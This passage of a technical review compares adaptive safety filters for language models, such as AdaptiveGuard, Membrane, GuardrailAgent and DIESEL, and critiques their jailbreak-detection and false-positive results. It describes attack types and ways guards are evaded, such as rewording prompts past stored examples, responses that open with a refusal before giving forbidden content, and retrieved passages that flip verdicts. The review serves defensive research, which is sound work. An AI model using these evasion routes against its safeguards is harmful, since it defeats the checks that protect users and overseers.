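All five methods increased refusals of harmless prompts, and fine-tuning increased them least. Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a collection of real prompts to ChatGPT. The test favoured fine-tuning in two ways. After training the guard, they reset its cut-off to keep the system's refusal rate the same. The ordinary prompts in the training set also came from WildChat, so the guard also learned what harmless WildChat prompts look like.

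WildChat is also an easy test of false positives. Two moderation tools had already screened its prompts and probably removed many of the harmless questions about dangerous subjects that guards tend to flag.

Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks in advance, so nobody designed attacks to get past the updated filters. They acknowledge that attackers who know how a filter learns may find ways around it. They also point out that learning from failures suits cases where each failure does limited damage. It is unsuitable where a single answer could cause a catastrophe, because the filter learns only after the failure.

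An output filter would need different training data. The variants of one jailbreak share a method that is visible in the prompt, but the answers they produce may have little in common apart from being harmful. To train a guard to judge responses, an operator would have to generate harmful answers of the same type, along with safe answers to the same prompts, as HaloGuard's developers did.

### AdaptiveGuard: learning from unfamiliar prompts

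AdaptiveGuard is meant to detect new attacks before they produce a harmful answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) designed it with Transurban, a toll-road company that had replaced its menu-based customer assistant with one built on a language model.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. The researchers then rewrote the same prompts in three forms they considered new to the guard. It blocked 50% of those in a special template, 20% of those embedded in computer code and 12% of those in an encoding. The groups are small, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

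These rewritten prompts look very different from ordinary English, which is what AdaptiveGuard relies on to detect them. Its guard is a fine-tuned GPT-2, an old language model with only 137 million parameters. During training, it sees 19,138 short prompts labelled safe or unsafe, plus 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection that teach it to separate unfamiliar text from familiar text. The detector then measures how far a new prompt lies from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one:

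d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the guard's internal representation of the prompt, μ is the average representation of the class, and Σ measures how much the training prompts vary in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance, in which a difference is large only if training prompts rarely differ that much in the same direction. Suppose f has two numbers that vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. A prompt that differs from the average by 3 in only the first number has a distance of 3 / 1 = 3, while one that differs by 3 in only the second has a distance of 3 / 3 = 1.

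Yang and colleagues set the threshold distance so that 99% of the training prompts fell within it. A prompt counts as unfamiliar if it is farther than this from both averages. On 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the detector found 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%. Some of the ten types may have resembled the jailbreaks in its training data.

A precision of 96.8% means that the detector flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the detector would flag about 36 ordinary prompts for every jailbreak it found. Each flag triggers an update, so these false alarms could teach the guard to block customers who write unusually. The experiments avoided the problem by updating the guard only on flagged prompts that were jailbreaks. In live use, someone would have to label the flagged prompts first.

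*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that harmful prompts resembling ordinary traffic may never trigger an update to the filter.

### Small weight updates and forgetting

AdaptiveGuard updates itself through LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much narrower matrices, so that the layer uses

W′ = W + BA

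Only B and A change during training. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, W has 589,824 weights. Yang and colleagues chose a rank of 32, so B and A together have 2 × 768 × 32 = 49,152 weights, about 8% as many as W.

In an experiment to measure how quickly it adapts, AdaptiveGuard received prompts of one jailbreak type, one at a time, and was tested after each update on 50 other prompts of the same type. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate (range 2 to 38). Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four (range 4 to 44). Encoded and translated prompts took the longest.

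These tests contained only unsafe prompts. A guard that learned to flag every encoded prompt, harmless or not, would have scored just as well.

Repeated training often risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Yang and colleagues tested for this by measuring the guard's F1 on the 954 ordinary prompts, 640 unsafe and 314 safe. AdaptiveGuard's median F1 after the final update was 0.852, and it varied by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard had a median F1 of 0.80. When the team updated all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of using LoRA, its median F1 was 0.800.

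F1 is a poor measure here because two thirds of the prompts were unsafe. Assuming F1 treats unsafe prompts as the positive class, a guard that flagged all 954 prompts would score 2 × 640 / (954 + 640) = 0.803. The fully fine-tuned version scored 0.800 or 0.801 on every attack type, so it had probably learned to flag almost everything. Even a score of 0.852 allows many false alarms, since a guard would get it by detecting 90% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagging about 43% of the safe ones. AdaptiveGuard's steady score suggests that LoRA left its verdicts on these prompts largely unchanged, but does not show that they were accurate.

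In another test, a single guard learned all ten jailbreak types in turn. It detected every held-out prompt. When training on each type stopped as soon as detection reached 95%, it detected 98% on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that the guard remembers earlier attacks, but they describe testing it on each type just after it had learned that type. This does not show whether the guard still recognised the first type after learning the tenth.

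### Membrane: storing the exception with the rule

Membrane, by Choi and colleagues, learns by updating its store without changing the guard's weights. Each entry contains conditions for blocking and allowing requests, along with the attack's strategy (one of eight named families or "other"), the action it requests and the kind of harm it aims at. An entry about weapons, for example, might block requests that use a research project as a pretext for practical instructions and allow requests for help with defensive safety plans.

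A language model can update the store using pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. It can tighten the conditions for blocking if the guard lets the harmful prompt through, and widen the conditions for allowing if the guard refuses the harmless one. In the experiments, every harmful prompt already had a harmless partner, but in live use the operator would have to find or generate one.

Choi and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time, which separates the effect of storing past prompts from that of rewriting them as general rules. Each row of the table adds one part to the row above. The figures are averages for chat prompts over six jailbreak attacks and the original, undisguised requests.

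| Version | Harmful prompts that got through | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Guard without a store | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| Past prompts stored with their verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| Entries rewritten as descriptions of attacks | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Conditions for blocking and allowing added | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| Entries learned from harmful and harmless pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% |
| Irrelevant entries discarded before the verdict | 11.2% | 3.9% |

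Storing past prompts unchanged helped a little and reduced false positives. Rewriting them as general descriptions blocked far more attacks, but it also made the guard refuse about seven times as many harmless prompts. Learning from pairs removed nearly all of those extra refusals. The pattern was similar but weaker on requests to AI agents that can use tools. The complete system let through 21.7% of harmful tasks, compared with 36.2% without a store, and 14% of harmless tasks were refused in both cases.

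The store became useful with few examples. Choi and colleagues score their filters by the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts allowed. They call this score F1, although it differs from the usual measure of that name. Seven harmful prompts and their partners raised the score by about 20 points, and the gain eventually reached 32.6 points with 80.

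Entries learned from one attack also helped against others, but only about three fifths of their benefit carried over. The guard scores about 60 with no store. With a store that had learned from a single attack, it scored 92.8 on that attack and 80.8 on the rest. Choi and colleagues describe this as keeping 87% of the performance, but that figure is the ratio of the two scores, so it includes what the guard achieves without the store.

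### Learning while in use

In the main comparison, Membrane learned from 80 harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts before testing, and its store then stayed fixed. It let through 0% to 22.3% of harmful prompts, depending on the attack, and refused 2.9% to 6.1% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, which had no such preparation, let through 28.8% to 67.2% of harmful prompts and refused 3.4% of harmless ones.

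In a second experiment, closer to an operator's situation, Choi and colleagues left one attack out of the store, then sent the filter a stream of prompts that used it. The filter had to decide on each prompt before learning from it. Averaged over the six attacks, learning reduced the share of harmful chat prompts that got through from 23.5% to 12.7% by the end of the stream, but raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 3.4% to 4.5%. For agent tasks, the share of harmful prompts that got through fell from 44% to 20%, while the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 6% to 14%.

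The filter learned least from an attack that repeatedly refines a prompt until it works. The share of those chat prompts that got through fell only from 17.2% to 16.4%. The largest drop was from 73.9% to 34.5%, for agent tasks reworded to sound persuasive. This drop came with the largest rise in refusals.

The harmless chat prompts in these tests were not very challenging, since human reviewers rated a sample of them 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how harmful they looked. Membrane refused 33.5% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts written to look harmful. The same guard without the store refused 56.9%, and Llama Guard 3 refused 18.7%. But Llama Guard 3 also blocked fewer plainly harmful requests than Membrane in a related test, 82.0% against 89.7%.

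Membrane would also make a chatbot too slow for most users if it checked every response. It took an average of 12.9 seconds per prompt on the team's hardware, mostly to decide which retrieved entries were relevant. Without that step, it took 2.3 seconds and scored 1.7 points lower.

### Other memories with exceptions

*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives independent evidence that storing exceptions helps. Its filter for requests to AI agents organises past harmful cases into a tree, with broad risks at the top and specific attack patterns at the bottom. Each specific pattern has a prohibition and an exemption. A quick check passes clearly harmless requests, and a language model judges the rest using the nearest prohibitions and exemptions.

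In a test with a 7-billion-parameter agent, SafeHarbor refused 89.2% of harmful requests and 9.1% of harmless ones. Without its exemptions, it refused 94.3% and 25.0%, close to Llama Guard 3's 96.0% and 22.7% as a prompt filter for the same agent. Replacing SafeHarbor's tree with a flat list of rules had a larger effect, reducing refusals of harmful requests to 48.9%.

Liu and colleagues built SafeHarbor's memory before these tests from a dataset of 4,956 harmful and 13,793 harmless cases, along with generated variants of the harmful ones, so it did not learn from failures during the tests. The results support the form of the memory's entries, but do not show how well SafeHarbor would adapt to new attacks.

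Other systems are also designed to keep a growing store from causing more false alarms. *SHE* (2026), another defence for AI agents, keeps the harmful and harmless sides of a boundary in one record. The filter in *From static to adaptive* holds new samples in a short-term memory that it doesn't search, and moves only novel attacks and high-quality examples to the permanent store. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates a store of responses as well as one of prompts, which is unusual.

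### Storing examples or retraining the guard

Choi and colleagues also compared Membrane with fine-tuning. They trained two guards, Llama Guard 3 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Membrane uses, on the prompt pairs that Membrane had learned from. They tested each guard on an attack it had not been trained on. The last column of the table gives refusals on OR-Bench-Hard before and after learning, with Membrane's store fixed.

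| Filter | Harmful prompts that got through | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts written to look harmful, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane, learning during the test | 12.7% | 3.6% to 5.4% | 56.9% → 33.5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3 | 0.9% | 17.5% to 20.4% | 56.9% → 94.1% |
| Fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 8.5% to 18.6% | 18.7% → 85.1% |

The fine-tuned guards stopped nearly every attack, but largely because they refused more prompts of all kinds. After training, Llama Guard 3 refused 85.1% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, so it had lost much of its ability to tell them from harmful ones. AdaptiveGuard's F1 test could easily have missed this kind of forgetting.

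The comparison is not quite fair to fine-tuning. Membrane kept learning from the new attack during the test, while the fine-tuned guards stayed fixed. When its store was also fixed, Membrane let through 23.5% of harmful prompts. The team also tested Llama Guard 3 on a separately generated set of attacks. An operator could raise a fine-tuned guard's cut-off to reduce false positives, though the guard would then miss more attacks, so a comparison at equal false positive rates would have been more informative.

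Peng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their tests, fine-tuning stopped the most attacks and added the fewest refusals. The difference probably lies in the training data and the tests. Peng and colleagues mixed thousands of real user prompts into the training set, reset the cut-off afterwards and measured false positives on similar prompts. Choi and colleagues trained on far fewer prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and measured false positives partly on harder ones. The harder prompts cannot fully explain the difference, because the fine-tuned Qwen3 also refused 17.5% to 20.4% of harmless prompts that looked ordinary. Fine-tuning on new failures seems to be safe only when the training set includes plenty of ordinary prompts, and neither team tested whether that would be enough to prevent refusals of harmless questions on dangerous subjects.

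Fine-tuning probably covers a wider range of attacks when an operator can generate many variants. Peng and colleagues gave the same variants to the few-shot method and the fine-tuned guard, and the few-shot method stopped fewer attacks, both familiar and altered. A store can cover more attacks by holding general descriptions instead of raw examples. Membrane's component test shows how much this helps and that the descriptions need exceptions.

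A store is faster to update than a guard model mainly because the change takes less time to check. New weights can change the guard's verdict on any text, so the operator has to test the whole guard again before releasing it. A new store entry affects only texts that retrieve it, and the operator can look for false alarms among those. Computing time matters little, since one LoRA update took 0.6 seconds for AdaptiveGuard and 2 seconds for Llama Guard's 8-billion-parameter version.

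Mistakes in a store are also easier to undo than mistakes in a guard's weights. If an entry causes false alarms, the operator can read it and then correct or delete it without changing the other entries. An operator who finds a bad weight update can restore an earlier version of the guard, but loses everything the guard has learned since.

An operator can use both methods in sequence. Adding an entry to the store can block close copies of a new attack within minutes. Meanwhile, the operator generates variants of the attack, collects harmless prompts, fine-tunes the guard on both and tests it. Once the new guard catches the attack reliably, the operator can remove the entry if it is causing false alarms.

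## Experiments on stores of past unsafe responses

Researchers have tested stores of past unsafe responses much less than stores of prompts. GuardrailAgent seems to be the only published system whose results let a reader work out how much a store of responses adds.

### Why responses might be easier to match than prompts

A jailbreak disguises the request, but the answer usually has to be plain to be useful, so one stored answer could match the outputs of many different jailbreaks. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) notes that prompt filters are sensitive to rewording that leaves the intent unchanged. Output filters avoid this problem, but they often rely on visible features of the text and may miss harm that is new or only implied.

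Pingua et al. (2024), in *Mitigating adversarial manipulation in LLMs*, measured how similar the answers to a harmful request are when the jailbreak changes. They combined 75 jailbreak prompts with four harmful requests, including one for fake news and one for a phishing email, and collected the answers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They compared each answer with the answer to the same request under another, well-known jailbreak. For each request, they sorted the similarity scores into high and low groups, and between 74% and 82% of the answers fell in the high group.

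This suggests that a few stored answers could cover dozens of jailbreaks. But the sorting method always produces two groups, whatever the scores are, so the result does not show how many answers would pass a fixed similarity threshold. The answers also responded to the same request, so they shared a subject. A stored phishing email might match other phishing emails but not answers about a different kind of fraud.

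A store also has to separate unsafe answers from safe ones. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) plots the embeddings of 1,024 model responses to three risky prompts. Safe and unsafe responses formed clearly separate clusters for two of the prompts and overlapped more for the third. Many of the safe responses were probably refusals, which look very different from harmful answers. A helpful but safe answer on the same subject would be harder to separate from a harmful one.

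### Why they might be harder

Safe and unsafe answers on a dangerous subject often share most of their vocabulary. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the examples of a security engineer who asks how an attack works to fix a flaw, and a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds. An answer's harmfulness depends mostly on how much usable detail it contains, and an embedding may barely reflect that.

*Safe-Embed* (2024) tested sentence encoders on pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. The encoders gave high similarity scores to pairs that differed only in context, and lower scores to pairs in which a word had two meanings or was used figuratively. An encoder can therefore separate "killing" a computer process from violence, but fail to separate a harmless question about poison from a harmful one when only the context differs. The same weakness would affect responses, which usually contain more context than prompts.

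Retrieved examples can mislead a model that would have been right without them. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes a moderation system whose input included a sentence about someone who put their head on their desk and cried, unnoticed. Without retrieved cases, the model treated this as ordinary sadness. Retrieval added past cases of mental-health risk that mentioned similar feelings, which led the model to raise a false alarm. The sentence did not come from a chatbot's response, but a supportive reply to a lonely user could easily cause the same error.

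The other difficulty is length. A response can run to several pages, with the harm in one paragraph. The data developers collect contains few such cases. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, only 3,122 of 144,721 unsafe responses (2.2%) had any safe text before the harmful part. The developers had to generate a second set, in which 51% did. A store filled from an ordinary collection would probably contain few responses that begin safely and turn harmful.

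### Checking a response in pieces

Suppose a stored unsafe passage has the embedding (1, 0), and a new response has one harmful passage at (1, 0) and four harmless ones at (0, 1). If the embedding of the whole response is roughly the average of its passages' embeddings, it is (0.2, 0.8), and its cosine similarity to the stored passage is 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.24. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would release this response, but it would block the response if it embedded each passage separately, because the harmful passage has a similarity of 1.

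Ronchetti tried this with long harmful prompts, using windows of about 256 tokens and averaging each prompt's two highest window scores. For embeddings from an encoder that could read the full text, windows raised AUROC only from 0.847 to 0.853. For the hidden-state comparison, they raised it from 0.722 to 0.828. The gain for embeddings was probably small because the harmful subject ran through most of these prompts. A test with one harmful paragraph in a long, harmless text would show more clearly how much windows can help.

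Averaging the two highest-scoring windows did slightly better on these prompts than using only the highest, 0.828 against 0.815 for hidden states, because the average is less sensitive to one odd window. But averaging suits an output filter less well, because it lowers the score when only one window contains harm. If that window scores 0.9 and the next highest scores 0.3, the average is only 0.6.

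Pieces can also lose the context that gives them meaning. When Ronchetti used windows to check answers against a source passage, the hidden-state AUROC fell from 0.607 to 0.562, because most windows ended before the answer began. In a harmful response, a line such as "repeat the last step with the other bottle" means little without the text around it. Overlapping windows help a little, and including the user's question with each window might too.

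An operator who checks responses passage by passage should store only the harmful passages of past unsafe responses. If the store also includes a harmless introduction, the filter will block other responses with similar introductions. The operator will also need a different threshold for responses than for prompts. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model that checks both, calibrates the two separately.

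### Checking a response while the model writes it

The first few sentences of a new answer match poorly against a store of complete answers. Openings are also ambiguous. The HaloGuard 2.0 paper gives the example of a sentence beginning "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or dangerous instructions.

Streaming guard models deal with this by requiring more evidence before they stop the response. The guard in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) can wait until it has found a set number of harmful tokens. HaloGuard 2.0 stops the response if one token has a harm probability of at least 0.975, or if two in a row reach 0.70. A store could use a similar rule, blocking the response after one very close match or two moderately close matches in a row.

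Results differ on how well guards time their decisions. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Two existing streaming guards, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, tended to stop responses before the unsafe content appeared. But the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) states that in nearly 86% of cases, Qwen3Guard's first flag fell within the sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe. The tests used different responses, and if most of those in Qwen's test were harmful from the first sentence, a guard that always stopped early would have done well.

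Stopping an unsafe response partway through saves computation as well as preventing harm. Yu and colleagues found that checking each sentence, rather than waiting for the complete text, saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe response, depending on the benchmark.

A store needs to embed only the newest passage at each check, so it processes fewer tokens than an ordinary guard model that rereads the whole response. A guard that rereads after every 32 tokens processes 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens for a 320-token response, five and a half times its length. Guards that score each token as it arrives, such as HaloGuard 2.0, also avoid the rereading.

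### How GuardrailAgent works

*GuardrailAgent* describes a filter with three stores, which researchers at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, built from public sources:

- about 2,400 jailbreak prompts from three public collections
- summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks, each describing a method of attack
- about 900 unsafe responses from JailbreakBench, a public collection of successful jailbreaks

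When a prompt arrives, the system's "input agent" compares it with the stored prompts and calculates a score from the three most similar. If the score is too low to block the prompt, the agent compares the prompt with the attack descriptions. A prompt that passes both checks goes to the protected model. An "output agent" then checks the model's response. If the response is a refusal, the system returns it. Otherwise, the agent compares it with the stored unsafe responses and blocks it if the similarity score is high enough. Both agents run on GPT-4.1-mini.

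The early exit for refusals saves time and should prevent the filter from blocking a refusal that repeats the user's request. It could also let harmful text through, because some responses begin with a refusal and then give the forbidden instructions. If the agent mistakes one of these for a refusal, it doesn't check the response against the store.

The developers tested the system with more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts of about ten types. They chose ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo as the protected models because these older models have weak safety training and would produce many unsafe responses for the filter to detect. The table compares the system's detection rates with those of Llama Guard 4, which also checked both prompts and responses. A prompt counts as detected if either check flags it.

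| Protected model | Llama Guard 4, prompt check | Llama Guard 4, both checks | GuardrailAgent, prompt check | GuardrailAgent, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.931 | 0.939 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.683 | 0.731 | 0.909 | 0.931 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.694 | 0.691 | 0.920 | 0.940 |

One of Llama Guard 4's figures for GPT-3.5-turbo must be wrong, because adding a second check cannot reduce the number of prompts that at least one check flags.

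GuardrailAgent had a considerable advantage on these tests. Its 30 summaries cover the papers that introduced at least four of the attack types in the test, and its prompt store contains examples of some of the same types. It detected every prompt of several types that use fixed templates. On prompts from WildJailbreak, a more varied collection, it still detected 87.5%, compared with 54.0% for Llama Guard 4. The result is weak evidence of how well it would detect attacks that nobody has written a paper about.

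The attack descriptions do seem to make the prompt check harder to evade. In another test, the developers reworded 1,440 jailbreak prompts to make them less similar to the stored ones. The rewording got 232 of them past the prompt store, but only 48 of those also got past the attack descriptions.

### False positives, time and cost

GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 16 of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged one. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, and the detection rates on ChatGLM3-6B held, about 6% of GuardrailAgent's flags would be correct, compared with about 42% of Llama Guard 4's. The 42% figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm. It would have been fairer to lower Llama Guard 4's cut-off until it also flagged 16 of the harmless prompts, then measure how many more jailbreaks it caught.

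Both false alarms that the developers describe came from the prompt store. A request for a debugging exercise for interns matched a stored prompt that told a chatbot to act as a coding mentor. A request for a one-day tour of Rome matched a stored request for a travel itinerary. As quoted, neither stored prompt looks like a jailbreak. GuardrailAgent had imported them automatically from a public collection of jailbreaks, and no one had reviewed the entries.

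All the harmless prompts were fairly bland, since ChatGPT wrote them when asked for legal and harmless prompts. They would have led to few safe answers on dangerous subjects, which are the safe answers most likely to resemble a stored unsafe response. The developers did not report a separate false positive rate for the response store.

The prompt check took 6.8 seconds on average and the output check took 3.6, for a total of 10.4 seconds. Most of that time was spent waiting for GPT-4.1-mini over the internet, so a local model might be quicker. A query that went through both checks cost about $0.009.

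### What the response store added

On ChatGLM3-6B, the output check raised detection from 0.931 to 0.939. This gain understates the check's value, because many of the prompts that passed the first check did not produce a harmful answer for the output check to catch.

The developers therefore ran a second analysis using only prompts that ChatGLM3-6B had answered unsafely, according to an automated judge. The prompt check missed 13.7% of these, and the response store caught 15.9% of the ones it missed. This added 0.137 × 0.159 = 2.2 percentage points to total detection, raising it from 86.3% to 88.5%.

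These percentages are based on very few responses. In the rewording test, the developers report that 4.9% of the 1,440 original prompts, or about 70, passed the prompt check and drew an unsafe answer. If these are the same cases, the store caught about 11 of them, and its true detection rate could plausibly be from 9% to 26%. The 0.8-point gain in the main test is also only about 12 prompts.

The table adds the other filters in the same analysis. AutoDefense, which uses several language models to judge each response, has no prompt check.

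| Filter | Unsafe cases that passed the prompt check | Share of those that the output check caught | Points added by the output check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 56.2% | 3.1% | 1.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 5.6 |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 2.2 |
| AutoDefense | 100% | 47.3% | 47.3 |

The output rates of 15.9%, 13.7% and 47.3% are not directly comparable, because each output check received a different set of responses. Out of every 1,000 unsafe cases, GuardrailAgent's output check received only the 137 that its prompt check had missed, while Llama Guard 4's received 408 and AutoDefense received all 1,000. The 137 may have been unusually difficult to detect, or they may have been easy if heavily disguised prompts led to plainly harmful answers.

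The results show only that the response store alone would have caught between 2.2% and 88.5% of the 1,000 cases. It caught 22, and it might also have caught some or all of the 863 that the prompt check stopped before the model could answer. The developers could have compared the output checks fairly by turning off the prompt checks and running every output check on the same unsafe responses, along with safe responses on the same subjects.

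One would expect a small store of whole responses to have a low detection rate. The store had 900 examples, all from one public collection, to cover every kind of harmful answer. *GuardrailAgent* suggests that jailbroken responses share patterns, such as accepting a malicious role or giving step-by-step instructions. Harmless recipes and repair guides also give step-by-step instructions, so a store that relied on such patterns would need a high threshold.

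### What GuardrailAgent learns from its failures

When GuardrailAgent's prompt check misses a jailbreak but its output check catches the response, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for the prompt store. To test this feedback loop, the developers started with an uninitialised system and no outside sources. In three runs on the combined set of jailbreaks, the prompt check's average detection rate rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after about 90 prompts.

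The gains depended on how much the prompts varied. Detection of four attack types based on fixed templates reached nearly 1.0 after a few examples, because new prompts closely resembled the old ones. Detection improved much less for two attack types that repeatedly rewrite the prompt. On chat prompts, Membrane's learning also helped least against an attack of this kind.

The test used only jailbreaks, so it could not show whether learning caused more false alarms. In normal use, if the output check wrongly blocked a harmless response, the loop could add the user's harmless prompt to the store. The filter would then block similar prompts before the model answered them.

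*GuardrailAgent* says in general terms that feedback updates all the system's stores, but the only step it sets out adds missed prompts to the prompt store. New entries in the response store come from public datasets, which the system finds by searching for jailbreak collections and ranking them by popularity. If both checks miss an unsafe response, neither the prompt nor the response enters a store. The output check would need its own second judge or human reviewer to find those misses.

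### DIESEL: comparing a response with listed concepts

A filter could also compare responses with descriptions of harm instead of past examples. *DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) does this while the model is writing. An operator lists unwanted concepts in plain language, such as "violence and violent crimes". DIESEL embeds them once, then uses the embeddings to influence each choice of token.

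At every step, DIESEL takes the five tokens that the model considers most likely. It adds each one to the response so far, embeds the result with a small encoder and compares it with the listed concepts:

safety = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to any listed concept)

score = probability + 15 × spread × safety

The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest safety values among the five candidates. DIESEL picks the token with the highest score. If all five candidates have safety values below 0.6, it stops and refuses.

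Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and their safety values are 0.6 and 0.8. If these are the lowest and highest safety values, the spread is 0.2. The scores are 0.6 + 15 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.4 and 0.3 + 15 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 2.7, so DIESEL picks the less likely but safer token. If the first token's safety value were 0.79 instead, the spread would be 0.01 and the scores would be about 0.72 and 0.42, so DIESEL would pick the more likely token.

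The steering probably weakens as a response gets longer, because one more token hardly changes the embedding of several paragraphs. The spread would then be close to zero, and only the rule that stops the response would still have an effect.

Ganon and colleagues tested DIESEL on three models with four kinds of jailbreak. Depending on the model and attack, the jailbreaks succeeded 5% to 93% of the time without a defence and 2% to 40% of the time with DIESEL. The largest drop was from 93% to 15%, for a Mistral model. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 to label responses as safe or unsafe. It misses many unsafe responses on public benchmarks, so the true success rates may be higher.

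DIESEL made the models 1.27 to 2.02 times slower. It lowered their accuracy by at most two points on three sets of ordinary questions. Those sets mostly test general knowledge and reading comprehension, so they do not measure how often DIESEL stops a safe answer about crime, medicine or weapons.

DIESEL cannot remove an earlier token, even if a later one makes the sentence harmful. Ganon and colleagues also expect it to perform poorly on vague categories such as misinformation, which a filter often cannot recognise without checking facts.

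An operator could replace DIESEL's concepts with past unsafe responses, but Ganon and colleagues did not test that. Descriptions may be a better choice than past responses, as they were for Membrane. However, Membrane also needed exceptions to keep false alarms down, and DIESEL's list has no exceptions.

### The missing test of a growing response store

Prompt-G, the filter that Pingua et al. built, has a vector database of 666 jailbreak prompts and 390 harmful questions, not past responses. Pingua et al. say that it uses the database to assess generated text, but the only check on responses is a classifier for toxic comments. If the classifier labels a response toxic, the model writes another, but a polite phishing email would probably pass.

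Pingua et al. report an attack success rate of 2.08%, but this figure is the share of questions that Prompt-G misclassified. It missed 2 of 190 harmful questions and wrongly flagged 3 of 50 harmless ones, for a total of 5 errors in 240 questions. The harmful test questions seem to come from the same collection as the stored ones, so some of them may already have been in the store.

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* describes the closest design to a growing response store. Its guards for an AI research assistant save the cases they process and look up similar ones at four stages: the user's request, the plan, the research and the final output. The system becomes more cautious if a similar past case was high-risk or the guard was unsure about it. The memory grows with use and covers outputs, but it holds all kinds of processed cases, not just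 confirmed failures.

No published experiment appears to have tested an output filter on new unsafe responses after adding the ones it missed to a store. Such an experiment would need to measure the detection rate as the store grew, and false positives on safe answers about the same subjects. It would also need to compare the filter with the same guard model without the store, at the same false positive rate.

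## Stress tests and theoretical limits

Extra text in a guard model's input can change its verdict, even if the text is harmless. This matters for filters like Class-RAG, which put stored examples in the guard's prompt.

### Harmless documents can change a verdict

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how guard models respond when their input also includes those passages. The study used Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which received the same kind of instructions as Llama Guard.

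The team collected 6,795 harmful prompts from seven benchmarks and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each. Every guard judged each prompt with and without the passages. Eight language models also answered the prompts with passages, producing 54,179 responses. The guards judged each response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the prompt that included passages. Only the passages differed, so a consistent guard would have given the same verdict both times.

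| | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed, average of five guards | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Changes from a right verdict to a wrong one | 72% | 64% of 150 checked by hand |

The passages raised the guards' miss rate on harmful prompts by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least consistent guard on prompts, but it was the most consistent of the three Llama Guards on responses. An operator who needs an output filter should therefore test the guard on responses.

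A single passage caused most of the effect. On responses, gpt-oss-20b changed 12.4% of its verdicts with one passage and 15.5% with eight, while the other guards' rates rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points as passages were added. Relevance also mattered a little, as replacing the relevant passages with random ones lowered the rate on responses by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five guards.

The passages tended to push the guards' verdicts on prompts towards "safe". On 1,569 harmless prompts written to look harmful, the guards changed about 14% of their verdicts, but only 33% of those changes were for the worse. She et al. suggest that guards associate informational text with safe content. On responses to the harmless prompts, however, 31 of 50 changes were for the worse. This fits the explanation less well, but the sample is small.

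Neither remedy tested worked well. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced verdict changes on responses for all five guards, but for four of them a larger share of the changes on prompts were harmful. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer reduced changes by about 0.5 points on prompts and 1.5 on responses. The smaller gpt-oss model used up its tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Where the product allows it, an operator could give the guard the user's original question without the documents.

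The 8.4% figure does not predict how often a store would mislead a guard. Stored examples have labels and are supposed to influence the verdict, so a changed verdict may be a correction. Class-RAG's guard also learned to use examples during training, unlike the guards in this test. But the effect of a single passage probably applies to stores too, and the effect of relevance may as well, because a store returns the most relevant text it has. An operator can measure how often a store misleads a guard by running the guard on labelled responses with and without the retrieved examples and counting the correct verdicts that the examples make wrong.

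### Safe text close to unsafe text

A stored failure can also block harmless text on the same subject, because one similarity threshold may not separate the two. The filter in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* is a useful test of this problem because it stores only harmful prompts. The table gives the share of prompts it wrongly flagged in tests on four sets of harmless prompts, with six protected models.

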